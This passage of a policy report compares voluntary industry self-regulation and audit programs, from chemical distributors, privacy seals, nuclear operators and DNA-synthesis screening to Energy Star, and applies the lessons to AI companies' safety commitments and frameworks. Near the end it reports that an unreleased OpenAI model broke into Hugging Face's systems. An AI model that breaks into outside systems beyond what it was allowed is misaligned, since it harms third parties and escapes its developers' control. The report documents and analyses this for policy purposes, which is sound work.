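Nash describes an association of chemical distributors that did expel members. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check how their distributors handled chemicals, and each manufacturer did so in its own way. Distributors grew tired of the repeated audits, so in 1991 their association created its own code, the Responsible Distribution Process. It later hired a single outside auditor whose findings were meant to satisfy everyone.

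The association suspended several companies for missing the first deadline for self-assessments in 1992. It expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and nine more for refusing to let auditors visit. It kept the names of the expelled companies secret, but an expelled distributor could still lose some of its suppliers.

By April 2000 the auditors had visited more than 120 distributors and told three to fix their systems and pay for another visit. Some manufacturers still weren't satisfied, because these audits confirmed only that a distributor had the right procedures, such as a written one for unloading trucks. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for a second kind of inspection at distributors that handled especially hazardous chemicals. This inspection described how workers actually carried out tasks such as unloading trucks.

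The textile industry's code was much looser. Association members could choose whether to adopt it, and about a third did. Many of them supplied companies such as Levi's and The Gap, which had codes of their own.

Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. An association that needs its members' fees will hesitate to punish them, but a manufacturer can find another distributor. This is plausible, but she proposed it as a hypothesis, and the distributors' record shows that the code was enforced, not that it reduced spills.

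The comparison by Lenox and Nash is also suggestive at best. It covers only four programs, which differed in their customers and industries as well as in whether they expelled anyone. Lenox presents the explanation as speculation.

### Privacy seals on websites

Website privacy seals provide a much larger sample and are much closer to an audit of training data, because they dealt with how companies handled data that outsiders couldn't see. Organizations began selling these seals in the late 1990s to websites that wanted to show they respected their visitors' privacy. The best known was TRUSTe, whose founders included reputable companies that preferred private certification to the rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was threatening to write. In 1999 the FTC endorsed the seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

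Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the sites with seals deserved them. His data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites and tested them automatically. It gave each site's sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared the results for about half a million popular sites with the lists of seal holders:

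| | Sites that passed | Sites that failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is useful to visitors only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

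TRUSTe's customers may have failed the tests more often because their sites were more complicated and had more ways to fail. Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

A stronger objection is that some of the sites that failed Edelman's tests may have kept every promise they made to TRUSTe. TRUSTe's rules dealt mostly with privacy policies and didn't forbid sites from sending a lot of email or bundling adware with their downloads. One certified site sent, or caused others to send, 485 messages a week to a single test address, and its privacy policy allowed the sharing that led to this. Edelman replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

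TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's findings. It said that 12 percent of applicants failed certification and that every site that passed had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both accounts could be true, because TRUSTe was describing a treatment effect, the changes it required of each site, while Edelman had measured which sites held the seal. If many bad sites apply, each can improve a little and the certified sites will still be worse than average as a group.

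Bad sites had little to fear from TRUSTe's enforcement. Edelman reports that TRUSTe revoked only two certificates in its first ten years. After January 2003 it received 3,416 complaints and decided that none required a member to change anything. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year for the seal, and TRUSTe earned that fee only if it approved them.

TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. None of the 61 sites that held the seal in July 1998 later failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 1.8 percent of members in January 2000 and 3.4 percent in January 2006. These figures cover TRUSTe's whole membership, while the 5.4 percent covers only members among the popular sites. Edelman had no test results from the early years, so he assumed that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. The trend therefore reflects which sites joined and left, not changes in any site's conduct.

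Edelman attributes the seal's survival to people learning slowly. In theory, visitors should have learned to ignore a seal that meant so little, and sites should have stopped paying for it. But the seal's early reputation came from sites such as Microsoft's and eBay's, and later members could benefit from that reputation for years. Hundreds of sites renewed every year, and a site could easily test whether the seal brought in more customers by showing it to only some visitors.

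BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, was stricter than TRUSTe. An applicant had to belong to its local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and pass a detailed evaluation. In the table, three of its members failed, compared with about seven expected at the rate for other sites, but the difference could be due to chance. When Edelman looked only at complex sites, the estimate for BBBOnLine turned negative, though this too could be due to chance. The data don't show that strict evaluation made BBBOnLine's members safer than average, but they weren't clearly worse, as TRUSTe's members were.

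Strictness also kept the program small. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and eventually stopped accepting new ones. A small program would be less of a problem for AI than for the web, because AI has only a handful of leading developers.

### Comparing the programs

The table compares these programs with Responsible Care. The entries for private benefit are rough judgments because none of the studies measured it directly.

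| Program | Private benefit | Outside check | Sanction | Regulatory threat | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001 | High: fewer injuries to pay for | Auditor checks procedures | Loss of certificate | Safety law already applies | 20% fewer injuries in the US; no further fall in Denmark |
| ISO 14001 | Modest, plus contracts with some buyers | Auditor checks procedures | Weak | Clean Air Act already applied | Larger emission cuts at certified US plants; other studies mixed |
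| 33/50 | Low, plus recognition and fewer inspections | None, but releases were public | None | Strong | From nothing to about 28% |
| Responsible Care: accidents | High | None at first; procedures from 2005 | Expulsion, unused in first decade | Growing regulation | Perhaps 29% fewer at first; no clear effect later |
| Responsible Care: pollution | Low | As above | As above | As above | No reduction; possibly an increase |
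| Responsible Distribution Process | High: keeps suppliers | Required visits to check procedures | Expulsion, used | Pressure came mainly from suppliers | Not measured |
| TRUSTe | Low, apart from marketing | Mostly the site's own statements | Two revocations in ten years | Eased after FTC endorsement | Members worse than average; effect on conduct unknown |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Low, apart from marketing | Detailed evaluation | Unclear | Eased after FTC endorsement | Members perhaps better than average; effect on conduct unknown |

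The table covers too few programs to establish a rule such as "programs work when private benefit is high and somebody checks". The programs differ in several ways at once, and researchers measured different things, from injuries to spam. Reasoning about private benefit could also become circular if we infer that a safety measure had a high private benefit from the fact that firms carried it out.

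The best-supported pattern is that programs attract poor performers when they admit members with little scrutiny and rarely or never expel them, as Responsible Care and TRUSTe did. OHSAS 18001 is a partial exception. Its auditors checked only procedures, yet in the United States it attracted the safer workplaces. The work of setting up the required system may deter firms that don't already take safety seriously.

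The evidence that outside checks improve voluntary programs is mixed. When auditors checked procedures, results were good under ISO 14001, undetectable under Responsible Care and contradictory under OHSAS 18001. None of these programs required auditors to measure the harm itself, as the auditors in Gujarat did, so the programs' records can't show whether a voluntary program with that kind of audit would do better.

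The factory studies also provide little evidence about how voluntary programs perform where the law sets no requirements. All the factories had to obey safety or environmental rules, and inspectors could visit them whether or not they joined a program. The privacy seals had much less legal support, and the largest has the worst record in the table.

The most useful missing evidence is probably about the chemical distributors, which had demanding customers, compulsory on-site audits and an association willing to expel them. Nash proposed comparing distributors that handle Responsible Care companies' products with those that don't. If the first group had fewer spills and accidents than similar distributors in the second, and the difference appeared only after the manufacturers began enforcing the code, there would be much better reason to think that buyers and suppliers can do part of a regulator's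 job.

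## Case histories of programs that lasted or failed

The statistical studies compared hundreds or thousands of firms but could rarely show how a warning about one plant led to a repair, or why it didn't. Case histories can show such mechanisms, but not how often they work, because people tend to write about programs that succeeded famously or failed badly, and each story has several possible causes. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine audit regimes in industries such as aviation, finance and medical software. They found that public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were costly and involved sensitive information, and where the risks to outsiders were serious or poorly understood. They acknowledge that their cases don't measure how well a regime works or establish causes.

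### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to obeying stricter federal ones. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its board consists mainly of utility chief executives, and members' dues pay for most of its work, so its inspections are not third-party verification in the strict sense.

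The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. The commission described inspections that took five or six weeks, two of them at the plant. About a third of the 20 or so inspectors were permanent INPO staff, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The inspectors watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and INPO discouraged them from working through checklists. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites this way every two years.

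INPO graded every site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and showed them every site's grade. About 40 percent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated the sites that had earned a 1 and didn't mention the others.

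This is the informal pressure that sociologists describe, but backed by a thorough inspection. The other executives knew who was lagging and could help, for example by lending experienced staff. The chemical industry's association moved in this direction in June 2000, when, according to Nash, its board decided to rank members on parts of Responsible Care and share the ranking with them.

A bad grade also raises a utility's insurance costs. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers their plants against damage and lost production. It sees INPO's grades and charges less for better-rated sites. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had tried leaving when the National Commission published its report, and the commission expected that the insurer's board would quickly discuss canceling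 coverage for any that did.

Nuclear utilities also have unusually strong private reasons to do what INPO asks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which includes a chapter by INPO, says that INPO has 22 members and an annual budget of about $110 million. That is around $5 million per member, plus the time of the staff they lend. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports an INPO executive's statement that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. If that is right, a utility that avoids one such shutdown every two years recovers its dues.

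### The regulator behind the peer pressure

INPO's best-known confrontation began in December 1984, when its inspectors started reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. Some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response didn't satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors, held more meetings and wrote increasingly blunt letters. Eventually the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top managers lost their jobs in 1988.

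Inspections, letters and peer pressure had not fixed Peach Bottom before the government closed it, although the industry took the case as proof of INPO's power. The regulator imposed the penalty, while INPO provided much of the evidence and then helped to make sure that the company couldn't reopen the plant with a weak plan. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* also reports that in INPO's first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to close plants or delay opening them until they had dealt with specific safety problems. Those companies also knew that the NRC could act if they refused.

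INPO escalates its sanctions gradually. Its chief executive speaks first to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the utility's board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership. INPO also tells a utility about any violation the utility is legally required to report, and makes sure the NRC hears of it if the utility does not report it.

For a long time the NRC did not treat INPO as a replacement for its own work. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations instead of doing its own inspections. This may be changing. Camacho reports that the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh also calls INPO's process far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.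 If the NRC reduces its oversight because of INPO's work, INPO will have weaker regulatory backing the next time a utility ignores its letters.

The public can't check INPO's judgments, because it keeps plants' grades and reports confidential. INPO argues that workers wouldn't speak frankly to its inspectors otherwise. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized INPO for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial.

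### How much of the safety record belongs to INPO

American reactors now run far more reliably than they did in the 1970s. INPO says the typical plant is available to produce more than 93 percent of its potential output, and that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are close to record lows. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says it is struggling to meet its goal of halving the number of significant equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level.

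In *Learning by Accident?* (1996), David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell tested whether nuclear plants improved after the Three Mile Island accident. They followed 47 plants through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991 and estimated the risk that each period would end in an unplanned outage. These outages matter for safety because most begin with a sudden shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and can set off further failures. The average period of operation lengthened from 26 days before 1980 to 53 days after 1985.

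That average includes periods that ended in planned maintenance, so David and colleagues also adjusted for factors such as how recently a plant had refueled. The risk of an unplanned outage still fell substantially, mostly after 1985. The improvement came mainly from plants that had done badly before the accident, while most of the others showed no significant change. Some of it may be chance, since plants that had an unusually bad stretch would tend to do better afterward anyway.

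It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. By the end of 1980 every American utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined, so there were no non-members to compare them with. At the same time, the NRC changed its rules to require better control rooms and more training, inspected plants more often, and in the late 1980s kept several closed for years. Between 1979 and 1988 the number of full-scale control-room simulators at US utilities rose from 12 to 71. Both INPO and the NRC had pushed for better training, and David and colleagues don't try to separate their effects.

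Financial incentives may explain part of the later improvement. Around 2000, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. A shutdown cost the new owners a lot of profit, whereas regulated utilities could often pass their costs on to customers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. It found that fires, unplanned power changes, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell after the sales, although such events are rare and the estimates are imprecise. Since both groups belonged to INPO throughout, membership alone can't explain the difference.

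Hausman doesn't conclude that profit is enough to keep reactors safe. The law limits what owners must pay after a catastrophe, and an owner that expects to close a plant soon has less reason to repair it. Her explanation also depends on a regulator strong enough to shut down an unsafe plant, because otherwise an owner could neglect safety without losing much production.

Routine measures can also miss a rare disaster as it develops. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaks had badly corroded the vessel around the reactor. GAO called it the most serious safety issue at an American commercial reactor since Three Mile Island. The corrosion became extensive even though the plant's owner was an INPO member and both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant. The NRC had allowed the owner to delay a shutdown for inspection.

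### Other industries and new reactor companies

Electric utilities ran a much weaker voluntary program for coal ash, the toxic waste from coal-fired power plants. After political opposition blocked regulation, the EPA accepted the industry's promise to follow its own action plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also runs nuclear plants and is a member of INPO, the nuclear industry's voluntary program. Since the same company was in both programs, its general attitude to safety can't explain why they turned out so differently. The nuclear program had inspectors, an insurer and a regulator that could close a plant.

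The trade association for offshore oil companies wrote safety standards and also lobbied against new rules. For years it resisted a requirement that every company have a complete safety management system. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power because doing so could damage its credibility as an inspector. The National Commission thought that oil companies could build something like INPO but would find it harder than the nuclear industry had. Drilling technology varies more than reactor technology, and a federal official warned that companies might not want competitors to see confidential information during inspections. AI developers would probably have the same worry about letting competitors' staff examine their training data, so INPO's use of inspectors from other companies would be hard to copy.

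New reactor companies are now a test of whether INPO can attract members without an accident to frighten them into joining. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join soon. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Most of these companies are years from selling electricity, and INPO has signed up 11 reactor suppliers overall, so this isn't yet a collapse. But newcomers haven't seen the savings that INPO brings to an operating plant, and some regard it as more red tape. They may reconsider because insurers use INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor.

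### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Makers of synthetic DNA face a problem much more like filtering training data. A customer submits a genetic sequence online and the company manufactures it. Nearly all orders are for ordinary research, but a few sequences could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. To screen an order, a company compares it with a database of worrying sequences and checks that the customer is a legitimate researcher. Software flags possible problems and people review the difficult ones.

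Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening procedure. The US government published voluntary guidance the next year. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity, which is impressive for a voluntary program. But someone looking for a careless supplier needs only one. Some non-members also screen orders, but others may do little or nothing, and the consortium can't fine them or stop them from selling DNA.

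The screening software is fairly cheap to run. The larger expense is paying experts to examine flagged orders and contact customers, and this review also delays delivery. As the price of DNA falls, screening takes up a larger share of what a company earns from each order. An honest customer gets the same DNA whether or not the company screens, so the company gains little from screening. The large companies that founded the consortium had the most to lose from a scandal, as Olson's theory would predict.

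Independent tests have found serious gaps. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that most of the suppliers they tested had filled orders that good screening should have stopped. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that several screening programs missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The developers released updates that caught most but not all of them. The second test shows why membership and written procedures are weak evidence that a filter works, since a company could have followed its procedure faithfully and still missed the problem until outsiders tested its filter.

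Government policy has leaned toward making screening a condition of doing business. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which scientists with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that screen. This would have given those suppliers a commercial advantage without legally requiring every supplier to screen. In May 2025 a new administration ordered its officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The UK's screening guidance, published in October 2024, was also voluntary. At the start of 2026 neither country legally required every supplier to screen, and suppliers that had invested in screening because they expected the American rule were still waiting for the commercial advantage.

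### A certified factory and an enforceable promise

In August 2012 the Italian company RINA certified the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. A local firm had done the inspection. About three weeks later, on September 11, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people. Survivors described locked exits and barred windows.

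A Pakistani court later ruled that the fire was arson and convicted two men. The ruling matters for deciding who was responsible, but the certificate was still wrong, because a safety inspection should establish whether workers can get out of a burning building, however the fire starts. Factories pay for their own certification under SA8000, as plants in Gujarat paid for their own pollution audits. The disaster shows that a factory could obtain a certificate without having exits that its workers could use, though a single case can't show how many other certificates were wrong.

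After the Rana Plaza collapse in Bangladesh in April 2013, clothing brands and two international labor federations set up the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. Signing was voluntary, but the Accord was a contract, and the unions could take a brand that broke it to binding arbitration. More than 200 brands signed the first five-year agreement. The brands paid for independent engineers to inspect their suppliers, and the Accord published the results for each factory. Brands had to help make repairs affordable and to stop buying from factories that refused to carry them out.

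The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with some two million workers. Its engineers found problems almost everywhere, from missing fire doors to overloaded columns. Most factories fell behind their repair schedules, but by 2018, when the first agreement ended, the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections. That is a substantial achievement, especially compared with the safety committees in Boudreau's experiment, which made no detectable difference to building repairs. However, the figure doesn't measure how many deaths or injuries the repairs prevented. The government and the rival Alliance were also pressing factories to improve, and nobody knows how many repairs would have happened without the Accord.

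The unions enforced the contract through arbitration. In 2016 they brought cases against two brands for failing to make sure their suppliers fixed hazards on time. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. Unlike a trade association, the unions represented the workers at risk and did not depend on the brands for fees.

The contract could also keep the program going after the publicity faded, but only until the contract expired. In 2020 a new Bangladeshi body run by manufacturers, brands and unions took over the inspections. Brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021 and extended it to Pakistan in 2023, more than ten years after the fire at Ali Enterprises. An AI developer could make a similar promise about training data by signing a contract with a customer or another outside group that could take the developer to arbitration. Signing would still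 be voluntary, but the developer couldn't quietly change the promise later.

### Energy Star and its imaginary products

Energy Star is a US government label for products that use less energy than ordinary ones. It isn't a safety program, but for years it relied on manufacturers to certify their own products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how government investigators tested this system by inventing four companies with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and cell phones. All four became official partners within two weeks. The investigators then sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

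Energy Star approved 15 fake products submitted by investigators, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. An automated system had checked that the clock's efficiency figures were plausible, but officials said that probably no one had read the description. The program approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a room air cleaner that the investigators' website showed as a space heater with a feather duster attached. When officials asked about a dehumidifier that seemed too efficient, the investigators confirmed the number by email, and the officials approved it.

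The results were different when the rules called for an outside check:

| What the rules required | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own word (16 products) | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Independent verification (4 products) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Energy Star rejected a ventilating fan after officials contacted the testing organization named in the application and learned that it had never tested the fan. A light bulb was rejected because it lacked certification from a designated laboratory. An air cleaner was the only product approved despite the stricter rule requiring outside testing. Its application left the laboratory's file number blank, and officials accepted an emailed assurance instead of asking the laboratory. The requirement was useful only when someone confirmed that the test had happened.

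Four products are too few to give a reliable success rate for outside checks. The investigation also doesn't show how many real products carried the label dishonestly, because GAO invented all of its applications and did not test goods already in stores. But a dishonest manufacturer had plenty to gain, since federal agencies had to buy efficient products, buyers of many labeled goods could get tax credits or rebates, and real companies contacted two of the fake firms hoping to place orders.

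Reform began before the report came out. The EPA's inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked, and in December 2009 the agency published a plan for independent testing of most kinds of products. The scandal increased the pressure to carry it out. *Uncovering Flaws in the Energy Star Program*, a column from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee published after the investigation, criticizes the agencies for moving quickly only after such alarming results. Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* describes the overhaul of standards and certification that followed. Since 2011, manufacturers have needed an independent body to certify their products, based on tests in a recognized laboratory, before using the label. Joining the program is still voluntary.

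Officials had defended the old system partly by pointing out that manufacturers tested one another's products. This sometimes worked. Complaints from competitors led the Department of Energy to question how LG tested some of its refrigerators, and the department later ordered the company to remove the label from some models. But anyone can buy a refrigerator and measure how much electricity it uses. AI developers can buy access to a competitor's model but not to its training data, so they have much less chance of catching a false claim about that data.

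## How AI companies have kept their voluntary safety commitments

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, first to the White House and then in their own rulebooks. In September 2026, six of them also promised to hire outside auditors. The record is short and most of the evidence comes from the companies, but it gives some idea of which promises they keep under competition.

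### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting publicly on what the models can and can't do, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and protecting the models' weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The companies said they would keep these commitments until laws covered the same issues. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether they did.

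In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. Two researchers scored every answer independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

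The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points, and no company got full marks. Companies that signed early did much better:

| When they signed | Number of companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Apple had about five months between signing and the cutoff, while the companies that signed in July and September 2023 had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would be a selection effect. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, all signed in July and averaged 74 percent. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37 percent, the same as several companies that signed in September. Signing early may therefore have mattered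 less than being a large developer with a lot at stake, as Olson's theory would predict. With only 16 companies, though, nobody can separate the effects of size, Forum membership and early signing.

Companies did worst at securing model weights, where the average score was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9 percent, which doesn't fit its breakdown by company.) The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 percent, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government.

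Every company, however, reported what its models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company that wants customers has to describe its product. The private benefit of attracting customers would have led companies to produce the same reports without any commitment.

These scores measure disclosure, not safety. A zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and the companies had promised to publish only some of what the questions covered. A company with excellent security might well keep the details private because they could help a thief. Secrecy is much harder to justify for rewards, which work only if outsiders know about them. A point doesn't guarantee good conduct. Meta got one for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual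 exploitation there.

The study also has no baseline. Some companies were testing their models for dangerous abilities before July 2023, so a high score doesn't show that signing changed anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies in future programs publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment and what they would not have done otherwise. Outsiders might still have to trust a company about what it would not have done otherwise, but they would at least have a dated claim to check.

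### Companies rewrite their own rules

Several developers also have a frontier safety framework, a policy that says which dangerous abilities the company will test for in its most advanced models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Because each company writes its own framework, it can lower its standards by changing the text, without breaking any commitment in it.

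In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than the competitor's.

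The same revision added a new kind of report on how well OpenAI's safeguards work. But Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause about competitors and said that testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary. The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

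Google DeepMind had put a similar condition into its framework two months earlier. Its decision to adopt some of the listed protections may depend on whether other developers do too.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of these recommended safeguards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

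Competitors' conduct was the main stated reason. Anthropic called the difficulty a "collective action problem" and argued that if one company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

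Anthropic's argument is a stronger version of the free-rider problem. In the six-firm example, a firm that does the work alone loses money but still makes the industry safer. Anthropic claims that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the careful company would fall behind and lose its influence over how others build AI. This could be true, but a company that didn't want to pause would also want to believe it. The claim remains untested because, by Anthropic's account, no developer had yet had to stop while others went ahead.

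Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such a study ends, more powerful models are available. Companies might also be unable to reach the highest level of security without government help.

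The earlier policy did lead to some expensive work. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons. It credits the policy with prompting it to build them and describes the cost as reasonable. It kept the parts of the policy it could afford, but dropped the commitment to pause before it had to carry out a pause and bear the cost.

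The new version also added duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and, in some circumstances, let outside experts review an unredacted or minimally redacted copy and publish their views. Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review when the policy took effect, though the company was running trials. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals. It describes these as "not hard commitments" but says it will openly grade itself against them.

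One of those goals is for Anthropic to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. Those records would give an auditor something to inspect. But the company can revise this goal, and it revises its policy often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, less than five months after version 3.0.

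OpenAI reconsidered its Preparedness Framework after an accident in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had changed several safety practices and was rewriting the framework. It had also concluded that another system, Astra, might have reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks. The nuclear and chemical industries also set up their programs after disasters, although the damage at Hugging Face was far smaller.

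### Late and missing reports

Developers usually publish a system card or model card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Some of these reports have come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

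Elon Musk's xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July and published the framework and a model card for Grok 4 in August.

A company that reported late may have run the tests, but customers and researchers had to decide whether to trust the model before they could read the results. Google and OpenAI also decided for themselves which releases their commitments applied to. The 2023 commitments made this easy, because the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. An audit program for training inputs would have the same weakness if developers could decide which training runs it covered.

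### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

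Industry wrote much of the Trump AI accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that the idea began with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the signing, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support and helped administration officials shape the text. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it.

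Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use. They cover risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
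- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

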